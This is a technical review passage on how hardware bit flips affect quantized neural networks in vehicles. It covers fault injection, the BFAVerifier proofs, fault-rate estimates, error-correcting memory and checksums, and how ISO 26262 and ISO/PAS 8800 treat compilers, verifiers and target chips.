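In float32, the number 0.5 has the exponent bits 01111110. Flipping the top one turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The same flip turns 1 into infinity and any number between 1 and 2 into NaN (not a number). BF16 has the same exponent bits, so these flips have the same effect there.

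An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so no single flip can move an int8 value by more than 128 steps. For example, 19 is 00010011, and flipping its sign bit gives −109. In the neuron from the first section, flipping the sign bit of the weight 127 gives −1. The sum falls from 7,427 to −3,965, and the output changes from 61 to −32. This is a serious error, but the output stays in the normal range.

Requantization also limits the effect of flips in the accumulator. Flipping the bit worth 32 raises the sum to 7,459, which still requantizes to 61. Flipping the bit worth 2³⁰ raises the sum above a billion, but clipping limits the output to 127.

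### Injecting faults into a driving network

Engineers usually estimate the effect of flips by injecting them in software and comparing the outputs. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues did this with a network that labels the pixels of driving scenes with classes such as road, lane markings, vegetation and sky. The network has 31.14 million parameters (weights, biases and batch normalization constants). The researchers first injected flips across all 32 bit positions of the float32 parameters and found that the sign, the exponent and the top three significant digits mattered most. They then injected 1,550 single flips into each of 100 groups of parameters and ran the damaged networks on ten test images.

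The scale factors of batch normalization were the most sensitive. If a factor lies between 1 and 2, a flip in its top exponent bit produces an undefined value, which spreads through the network and ruins the whole output.

The effect of some flips can be calculated without fault injection. The last layer has one bias for each of six classes, and all six have a 0 in the top exponent bit. Flipping that bit makes the bias enormous in magnitude, so the network predicts that class at every pixel if the bias is positive and at none if it is negative. The researchers used how often the network predicts each class to calculate that such a flip would mislabel 37.29% of pixels on average. Injection gave 34%, and they attribute the difference to sampling.

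They also removed 99% of the parameters, which barely changed the accuracy but made the network more sensitive to each bit flip. With 8-bit weights, the smaller network takes 0.31 MB, compared with 118.77 MB for the original, so at the same flip rate per bit its memory has about 380 times fewer flips. The risk per hour depends on both the number of flips and the network's sensitivity to each one.

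In radiation testing, engineers run the chip in a particle beam that causes as many upsets in hours as normal use does in years. The beam also reaches accumulators and control logic, which software injection into the parameters leaves out, but tracing a given error to the bit that caused it is harder than with software injection.

Neither method can exclude rare but critical bits. The sample size of 1,550 comes from a formula that allows an error margin of 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Even if none of those flips is harmful, up to about 0.19% of all flips could be. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an attack that made an 8-bit image classifier malfunction by flipping 13 of its 93 million weight bits. Random sampling would almost never find that combination.

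### Proving that single flips are harmless

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, present BFAVerifier, which they describe as the first sound and complete verifier for these attacks. Given a set of inputs, a number n and a network with 4-bit or 8-bit parameters, BFAVerifier decides whether flipping up to n bits in any one parameter can change the class the network assigns to any input in the set.

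Trying every flip separately would take too long. There are 162 ways to flip one to four bits of an 8-bit parameter, so a network with 109,700 parameters has almost 18 million versions with one damaged parameter. BFAVerifier covers many of these versions with one calculation.

#### Treating a weight as unknown

BFAVerifier replaces one parameter at a time with an unknown value in an interval. If the parameter is 19 and the attacker can flip one bit, the possible values are −109, 3, 17, 18, 23, 27, 51 and 83. BFAVerifier analyzes the interval from 3 to 83 and the value −109 separately, because a single interval from −109 to 83 would contain many values that no flip produces. It would also mix positive and negative weights, which makes the bounds much looser.

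It then bounds every neuron with linear expressions, as GPUPoly does. The usual method assumes fixed weights, so Zhang and colleagues developed new bounds for an unknown weight multiplied by the output of a ReLU neuron. If the weight lies between 3 and 83, the product lies between 3 times the neuron's lower bound and 83 times its upper bound. Bounding the weight and the ReLU together gives tighter bounds than handling one after the other.

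If the margin stays positive, no permitted flip in this parameter can change the class. Otherwise the tool splits the interval in two and checks each part. In the example, the parts are 3 to 27 and 51 to 83, because no flip gives a value between 27 and 51. The tool continues until it has proved every part or reaches a single value that it can't prove.

#### Deciding the remaining cases exactly

The parameters that remain go into an integer program (see the section on integer networks). Each possible flip gets a 0-or-1 variable, and exactly one of these variables equals 1. For a parameter w with possible values w₁, w₂ and so on, the program uses

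w + (w₁ − w) × δ₁ + (w₂ − w) × δ₂ + …

as the weight. If δ₂ is 1, for example, the weight becomes w₂. Gurobi then searches for a flip and an input that together change the class. If it finds none, the network tolerates every permitted flip.

This works because a digital flip has a finite list of outcomes. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) studied the case where every parameter can drift by any amount within a small tolerance, as in analog chips. The program then has to multiply two unknown real numbers, the weight and the activation. Wurm proves that finding a harmful fault is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even if the network has no non-linear functions and the tolerances are very small. Mixed-integer programs of reasonable size can't express such a problem unless two complexity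 classes that researchers believe to be different are equal. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is when only one parameter is uncertain.

#### Results

The table shows the networks for which Zhang and colleagues checked all parameters and reported exact counts. Each task combines a network, an input set and a number of flips, and the tool had an hour per task. Before any flip, all the networks gave the right answer for every input in the set.

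| Network | Bits | Parameters | Flips | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 6 layers of 50 | 8 | about 13,300 | 1, 2 or 4 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Six small MNIST classifiers, unchanged images | 8 | 8,280 to 52,460 | 1 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 100 | 4 and 8 | 109,700 | 1, 2 or 4 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 4 and 8 | 129,900 | 1, 2 or 4 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

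Larger networks tolerated flips better. For the last two networks, the bound analysis took about 12 minutes per task for unchanged images and 34 minutes when each pixel could also change by up to 2 or 4 brightness levels. It took about six minutes for the aircraft networks and between 30 seconds and six minutes for the small classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the bound analysis on classifiers with up to 6 million parameters, but only for a random sample of up to 100 weights and 100 biases in each layer. Across all their 8-bit MNIST networks, the analysis proved 96.19% of the sampled parameters safe against one bit flip when pixels could change by up to 4 levels. Checking each flip separately did not prove any more of them safe, and it took 488 GPU hours instead of 15.

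The main gap for a vehicle chip is that BFAVerifier's proofs do not cover requantization, because they assume that the chip stores the parameters as integers but converts them back to floating point to calculate. The method can handle convolutions in principle, but the researchers did not test any, and the bounds are looser because each weight appears at many positions. Each proof also covers only one damaged parameter, while the network with 129,900 parameters has 8.4 billion pairs that could be damaged together.

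### An attacker and a random fault

An attacker needs only one harmful flip, and BFAVerifier found one in 133 of the 165 aircraft tasks. Radiation, however, flips bits at random. For the same networks, the tool proved on average between 98.0% and 99.9% of the parameters safe, depending on the property. If a random upset is equally likely to hit any bit, it therefore has at most a 0.1% to 2% chance of causing a violation.

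Multiplying this chance by the rate of upsets gives a rate per hour. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite a figure for SRAM, the memory on the chip, of 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ flips per bit per nanosecond, or 4.8 × 10⁻¹² per hour. An aircraft network with about 106,000 parameter bits would therefore have about 5 × 10⁻⁷ upsets an hour, of which between 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 × 10⁻⁸ could be harmful. This rough calculation is cautious in treating every unproved parameter as harmful, but it ignores the chance of a second flip before the program reloads the weights.

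The upset rate is uncertain. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also cite an estimate that a network with more than 10 million parameters has a 10% chance of at least one flip in a month. With the SRAM figure and 32-bit parameters, the chance would be 67%. Real rates depend on the memory technology, altitude and shielding.

A probability bound can also cover many faults at once. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) assumes that neurons fail independently with probability p. It bounds the chance that the failures disturb a neuron's incoming weights by a fraction α or more of their total size:

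chance ≤ exp(−n × q × d), with d = α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p))

Here n is the number of neurons in the layer, and q measures how evenly the weights are spread. With n = 100, q = 1, p = 0.001 and α = 5%, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The bound covers only crashes, in which a neuron stops contributing, whereas a flipped sign bit can make a weight large and wrong. It limits the change in the weights, not in the predicted class, so a verifier would still have to show that the margin survives a 5% change.

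### Faults during the calculation

BFAVerifier does not cover faults in activations, accumulators or control logic. Its approach could extend to some of these faults, because an INT8 chip still produces an 8-bit number for a neuron when something goes wrong in computing it. A verifier could let that neuron take any value from −128 to 127 and check whether the margin stays positive. A proof would cover every fault in the neuron's multiplications, sum and requantization, without a model of the circuit.

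The analysis would need one run per neuron instead of one per parameter, but the intervals would be as wide as the format allows, so many runs would fail. It would also miss faults that affect several neurons. A broken multiplier corrupts every neuron the chip assigns to it, and a wrong address can corrupt a whole layer. A carmaker has to detect the resulting errors while the program runs.

### The hardware metrics in ISO 26262

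ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware faults. For ASIL D they are:

- Single-point fault metric, at least 99%. Of the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, at most 1% may come from faults that can violate the safety goal on their own and that no safety mechanism catches.
- Latent fault metric, at least 90%. Of the remaining failure rate, at most 10% may come from hidden faults that do harm only together with another fault, such as a broken error detector.
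- Residual risk, less than 10⁻⁸ violations of the safety goal per hour from random hardware failures.

For ASIL B, the level that Guo assumes for lane keeping, the standard recommends 90%, 60% and 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Faults that cannot contribute to a violation count as safe faults, so proving that some bit flips are harmless could improve the first metric. Suppose a detector catches 98% of the flips in a weight memory. If every flip is dangerous, 2% go undetected, and the memory on its own misses the ASIL D figure. If a verifier proves that 60% of the flips are harmless and the detector catches 98% of the others, only 0.8% of all flips are dangerous and undetected, and the memory reaches 99.2%.

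An assessor would have to accept that the proof describes the real chip. The proof would need to use the chip's integer arithmetic and cover all the inputs that matter for the safety goal. A proof that covers only inputs close to 20 test images would not be enough.

The hourly target is much harder to meet for a large network. With 8-bit weights, the driving network of Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues has about 249 million bits. At the SRAM rate, it would have about 1.2 × 10⁻³ upsets an hour, or one every 35 days of operation. To stay below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, fewer than one upset in 119,000 could be dangerous and undetected. Showing this by random injection would take about 360,000 flips without a failure, and the memory would still take up the system's whole allowance for dangerous failures.

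### Proofs compared with protection mechanisms

Error-correcting memory solves most of this problem without any knowledge of the network. A common code adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, corrects any single flip in the group and detects any two. If the chip repairs the weights of the driving network once an hour, the probability that two independent upsets hit the same group is about 2 × 10⁻¹³ per hour. This calculation does not cover a single particle that flips several neighboring bits, which designers guard against by spreading neighboring bits over different groups. Researchers have also shown that Rowhammer can defeat such codes.

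Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, avoid the extra memory by storing the check bits in the low-order bits of less sensitive weights. Their stronger code protects the top bits of 12 weights at a time and corrects up to 12 flips among them. They prove that flipping the sign bits of any number of protected weights can't defeat it, because each group contains only 12 sign bits. An attack with 500 chosen flips reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 10.1%, no better than guessing, and the code restored it to 94.9%.

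They also report almost full accuracy when 12% of the bits are wrong, but they assume that faults hit only the protected weights and never the layers that hold the check bits. Each group has 48 protected bits and 88 check bits. If 12% of all these bits flipped, a group would contain about 16 errors on average, which is more than the code can correct. Error rates this high occur when a chip runs at very low voltage, not from radiation on the road.

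No code on the weight memory detects a wrong multiplication. Running the network twice and comparing the results catches most errors of this kind. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues call full duplication highly effective but prohibitively expensive for small devices. Some designs duplicate only the most critical layers. Others add a check that costs much less. For a layer that multiplies the inputs x by a weight matrix W, the sum of all outputs must satisfy

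Σ_i Σ_j W_ij x_j = Σ_j (Σ_i W_ij) x_j

A layer's matrix-vector product y = Wx can be checked by testing whether Σ_i y_i equals Σ_j (Σ_i W_ij) x_j. The compiler can compute the column sums Σ_i W_ij in advance, so the check adds about as much computation as one more neuron. In integer arithmetic without clipping, the two sides are exactly equal, and a single wrong y_i always breaks the equality. In floating point, the check needs a tolerance for rounding error.

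Range checks add even less overhead. They limit each activation to the range seen during calibration, or limit each weight when the chip reads it, as *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations* proposes. They work well in float32, where the worst flips produce enormous numbers, but help less in INT8, where a flip can turn a weight into a value such as −109 that is still within the normal range.

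| Method | Covers | Misses | Cost while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of tolerance | every modeled flip, for the stated inputs | several damaged parameters, faults outside the model | none |
| Error-correcting memory | one flip per group of stored bits | wrong calculations | 12.5% more memory |
| Duplicated execution | most calculation errors | faults that affect both runs alike | twice the computation |
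| Layer checksums | wrong sums | requantization and other steps after the sum | about one neuron per layer |
| Range checks | very large values | wrong values within the range | a comparison per value |

Zhang and colleagues suggest using BFAVerifier's proofs to choose which parameters to protect. Its list of unproved parameters contains every parameter in which a flip could do harm, so a designer can store copies of only those. The researchers tested an 8-bit classifier with five layers of 50 neurons on 20 images. For each image, BFAVerifier proved about 99.9% of the parameters safe against a single flipped bit, but some flip could still change the class. Protecting the remaining 0.1% would be enough for that image if the attacker flips only one bit, but not necessarily if the attacker flips several bits of one parameter. A carmaker would need to combine the lists for every input the vehicle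 may meet and repeat the analysis whenever the weights change, whereas error-correcting memory protects any weights.

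## What do automotive safety standards ask for on this step?

Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires developers to rate each tool by the harm its errors could do and by how likely the rest of the process is to catch them. This includes the tools that turn a trained network into a program for the chip. The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware faults, but none for errors in these tools. Newer documents on AI safety add a general duty to examine what changes between the development computer and the vehicle, but leave the choice of evidence to the manufacturer.

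### Tool confidence levels

The rating combines two judgments, which ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2016), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, explains:

- Tool impact. A tool gets TI1 if there is an argument that its malfunctions can neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor hide one. Every other tool gets TI2.
- Tool error detection. TD1, TD2 and TD3 stand for high, medium and low confidence that the process will prevent or detect the tool's wrong outputs.

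A tool with TI1 always has tool confidence level TCL1. For a tool with TI2, the level has the same number as the error detection rating, so TD3 leads to TCL3.

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For a TCL2 or TCL3 tool, the developer has to justify trust in the tool through experience from earlier use, an evaluation of the maker's development process, validation, or development under a safety standard. Guo explains that for a TCL3 tool at ASIL D, ISO 26262 highly recommends validation and development under a safety standard. At ASIL B, the level Guo assumes for lane keeping, it highly recommends experience from earlier use and evaluation of the development process.

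The level applies to a specific use of a tool. For example, Guo rates a simulator's tool impact as TI1 if it only provides a quick check before full tests on the hardware, and TI2 if its results replace some of those tests. ZVEI warns that removing a redundant tool from the chain can invalidate the ratings of the remaining tools.

### Rating a quantizer, a compiler and a verifier

These ratings are illustrations, because the real ones depend on each project's process.

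| Tool | Wrong output | Level if nobody checks | Check that could justify TCL1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantizer | a scale that clips rare large values | TCL3 | a proof of the property on the integer network |
| Inference compiler | code that computes a different function | TCL3 | an equivalence check of every build |
| Verifier | a false proof | TCL3 | a second verifier that uses a different method |

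ZVEI gives the example of a code generator, which resembles an inference compiler. The generator is TCL3 if nobody checks the generated code. It becomes TCL1 if developers verify the code fully, run a checker written for that generator, or generate the code with a second tool and compare the results. An equivalence proof can serve as the checker. The carmaker then does not have to qualify the compiler. This saves a lot of work with open-source compilers such as TVM because, as Guo notes, open-source tools are hard to qualify.

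The check has to cover every build that ships and every kind of error that matters. Volta, for example, would miss an accidental conversion to float16. A checker can also miss errors, so it is rated at tool impact level TI2. If nothing else would reveal its mistakes, the carmaker has to qualify the checker instead of the compiler. This is still easier if the checker is smaller and changes less often than the compiler.

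A second compiler is a weaker check for neural networks than for ordinary code. ZVEI reasons that two tools are unlikely to fail in the same way, but Texas Instruments' compiler is a version of TVM, so comparing its output with TVM's could miss an error they share. Floating-point outputs also differ slightly between correct compilers, so the comparison needs a tolerance.

Guo suggests medium confidence in catching a faulty code generator in traditional applications, because the wrong code would probably not compile. The bug studies showed that inference compilers often fail without such a warning.

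The quantizer's rating depends on what the developer claims. If a verifier proves a property of the integer network for a set of inputs, no quantizer error can have broken that property for those inputs, whatever scales the quantizer chose. The proof doesn't cover other inputs or properties.

A verifier's output never enters the car, but a false proof can hide an error if the proof replaces tests. For the same reason, ZVEI rates a static code analyzer TCL3 if no other test looks for the errors the analyzer may miss. Tsao and Talbot's tests of αβ-CROWN showed that this concern is realistic.

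### Back-to-back testing

In a back-to-back test, developers feed the same inputs to the model and to the code on the target chip, and compare the outputs. ISO 26262 recommends this test for software developed from a model, and more strongly at ASIL C and D.

The choice of reference determines what the test can find. *SNN-MLIR* (2026) describes a compiler for spiking networks, whose neurons exchange brief pulses. Its int8 version of a small network gave identical outputs on a desktop processor and a RISC-V microcontroller, but both differed from the float32 reference in the same 83 of 20,000 output cells. For a second network, both differed from the reference in 8% of cells. A comparison with the float32 model therefore needs a tolerance wide enough to accept quantization errors, and the test can miss a small compiler bug whose effects fall within that tolerance. A comparison with the integer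 model can require exact equality.

Exact agreement between machines is not guaranteed. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) tested eight targets, including a Raspberry Pi and NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, and concluded that INT8 results are not portable between them. A desktop run is therefore a safe reference only if someone has shown that it uses the same arithmetic as the chip. The paper also warns that these differences threaten safety designs that run a network on two kinds of processor and rely on the answers agreeing.

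An average measure of agreement can also hide large errors. *EdgeMark* (2025), a benchmarking system for small devices, defines deployment error as the average normalized difference between the output on the device and the output on a PC. If 999 test frames match exactly and one is wrong by the full output range, the average is 0.001. An error of 0.001 on every frame gives the same average but is probably harmless.

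Back-to-back tests leave three things untested:

- Untried inputs. If 3 million independent frames show no disagreement, the disagreement rate is below about one in a million with 95% confidence. That takes 28 hours of video at 30 frames a second, and neighboring frames are so alike that the real requirement is much higher. A rate of one in a million would still mean a disagreement every nine hours.
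- Errors that the model and the code share. If the quantizer clips a value in the integer model, the chip clips it too, and the comparison succeeds.
- Unusual numbers inside the network. ISO 26262 has developers measure which statements and branches their tests execute, but in generated network code a single image executes almost every line. The weighted sum runs through the same loop whether its result is ordinary or close to overflow.

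Coverage is one of the conditions in ZVEI's first route to TCL1, so neural network code can formally satisfy that route more easily than its rating suggests.

### What the AI documents say about the target chip

The main automotive document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers systematic errors, random hardware errors, and errors that come from a network's limitations. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO produces faster than a full standard. ISO sells it for 227 Swiss francs, and the public previews give its scope and table of contents but not its clauses on testing and tools.

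*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates many of the specification's requirements in a worked example. Hawkins is a safety researcher at the University of York and a member of the British committee that mirrors the ISO group. According to Hawkins, developers have to identify the differences between the development environment and the target execution environment, evaluate whether these could affect the safety requirements, and define measures against them if necessary. Quantization, fused layers and a different rounding rule all seem to count as such differences. Developers also have to test AI components both alone and in the integrated system. ISO 26262 still applies to hardware faults and ordinary systematic faults, which presumably include compiler bugs.

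A draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 covers this step in only about a page, in an annex that gives guidance, not requirements. The section is about the target environment and has headings on demonstrating safety there, optimizing parameters, training a small network to imitate a larger one, and analyzing differences. According to the draft's introduction, AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements, so the document instead supports an argument specific to each project.

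Clause 15 of the published version of ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in AI frameworks and tools. Validas, which sells tool qualification, says on its page *ISO/PAS 8800* that the tool confidence principles of ISO 26262 apply directly. But the specification gives no specific guidelines for tools that themselves use AI, like the language model that optimizes GPU kernels in Volta's tests.

The general ISO/IEC report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469, is available in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts AI technology into three classes:

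- Class I: existing safety standards are enough.
- Class II: existing standards need additional methods.
- Class III: no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently.

One system can contain components from several classes. The report puts the C++ libraries beneath a network in Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in Class II or III. It lists TensorRT, Glow and TVM as technology elements, separately from machine code compilers such as GCC, but the list does not include methods for checking them. The report also has clauses on compression and physical testing. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements.

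None of these documents rules out formal proof as evidence. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification on verifying and validating AI systems, treats formal methods as a complement to testing and notes that ISO 26262 recommends them for certain safety-critical systems. The draft went back to its committee in October 2025.

Carmakers are still at an early stage with ISO/PAS 8800. For their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed industry professionals and researchers. Some knew the specification, but companies largely lacked formal procedures for following it. Participants in the twelve first-phase interviews also mentioned the burden of testing many variants where software meets hardware. This burden grows with every chip and compiler version a carmaker supports.

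### What the makers' certificates cover

Quadros (2023) writes in *Software on wheels* that a compiler generally counts as TCL3 and that qualifying one can take several person-years. Arm therefore sells a C/C++ compiler that TÜV SÜD, a German testing organization, has certified for use up to ASIL D. The certificate provides assurance that the toolchain meets safety criteria and process requirements. It does not mean that the compiler is free of errors, and the package includes a list of known safety-related defects along with a safety manual. CompCert's proof, by contrast, covers the result of each compilation.

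The certificate covers the translation from C or C++ to machine code, which is useful for a small network that runs as generated C. It does not cover the quantizer or the generator that produced the C. Arm also certifies about 200 functions of its C library, and a developer whose network uses exponentials would have to check that the exponential function is among them.

Other makers' claims cover the numerical result less directly. Texas Instruments' ASIL D claim for the TDA54 applies to the chip. NVIDIA has certified kernels for its safety runtime, but its planned reference checker allows a tolerance, so passing it would not show that a kernel is bit-exact. A carmaker can rely on such claims for the hardware and the runtime but still needs its own evidence that the network's outputs are correct.

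### An example argument for one int8 network

A hypothetical int8 network predicts collisions and is about as large as the one Mistry and colleagues verified. It has 60 neurons with at most 40 inputs each and runs as generated C on one core of a microcontroller. The safety claim is that the "collision" score is higher than the "no collision" score for every input in a stated set of dangerous situations.

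| Link | Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The property and the input set express the safety goal | hazard analysis and driving tests | assumption, supported by tests |
| The sensor software delivers the integers that the verifier assumes | tests on the vehicle | test |
| The integer network has the property | integer verifier, with a second one as a check | proof |
| The code rescales sums as the verifier assumes | run on the chip for every possible sum | exhaustive test |
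| The rest of the C code matches the integer network | equivalence check | proof, not yet reported for int8 code |
| The machine code matches the C code | CompCert, or a certified compiler | proof, or assumption backed by a certificate |
| Every run gives the same answer in time | one core, a check for overflow, a static timing bound | proof, assuming a correct model of the processor |
| Hardware faults rarely cause an undetected error | error-correcting memory, duplicated execution | assumption, based on estimated fault rates |

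The exhaustive test is feasible because the network is small. With zero points of 0, a neuron's weighted sum lies between −650,240 and 650,240 (40 × 128 × 127 = 650,240). That gives about 1.3 million values per neuron and 78 million for the network, even if every neuron has its own scale and bias. At an assumed 20 cycles per value, the test takes about five seconds on a 300 MHz core. The developer has to compile the rescaling step as a separate function so that the test runs the same machine code as the car.

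The chain proves the safety claim only if all the assumptions in the table hold. It also has to compensate for weaknesses in the tools. For example, if the integer verifier uses Gurobi, the second verifier should work directly on bits, because that would not require choosing a small constant ε.

On an accelerator with closed kernels and no public hardware model, a carmaker could not prove that the compiled code matches the integer network, and each exhaustive test would cover only one kernel at one scale. The carmaker would have to rely on back-to-back tests for most of the step from the integer network to the chip, so the proof would apply to a network that the chip has been shown to match only on test frames.

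No public safety case appears to have used such a chain from end to end. Hawkins's published example, an argument for a network that detects stop signs, lacks a complete chain. His evidence includes tests and formal verification of the trained model's robustness to haze. He assumes that somebody else deals with random hardware failures and systematic faults in the execution platform, and this assumption covers most of the links in the second half of the table.
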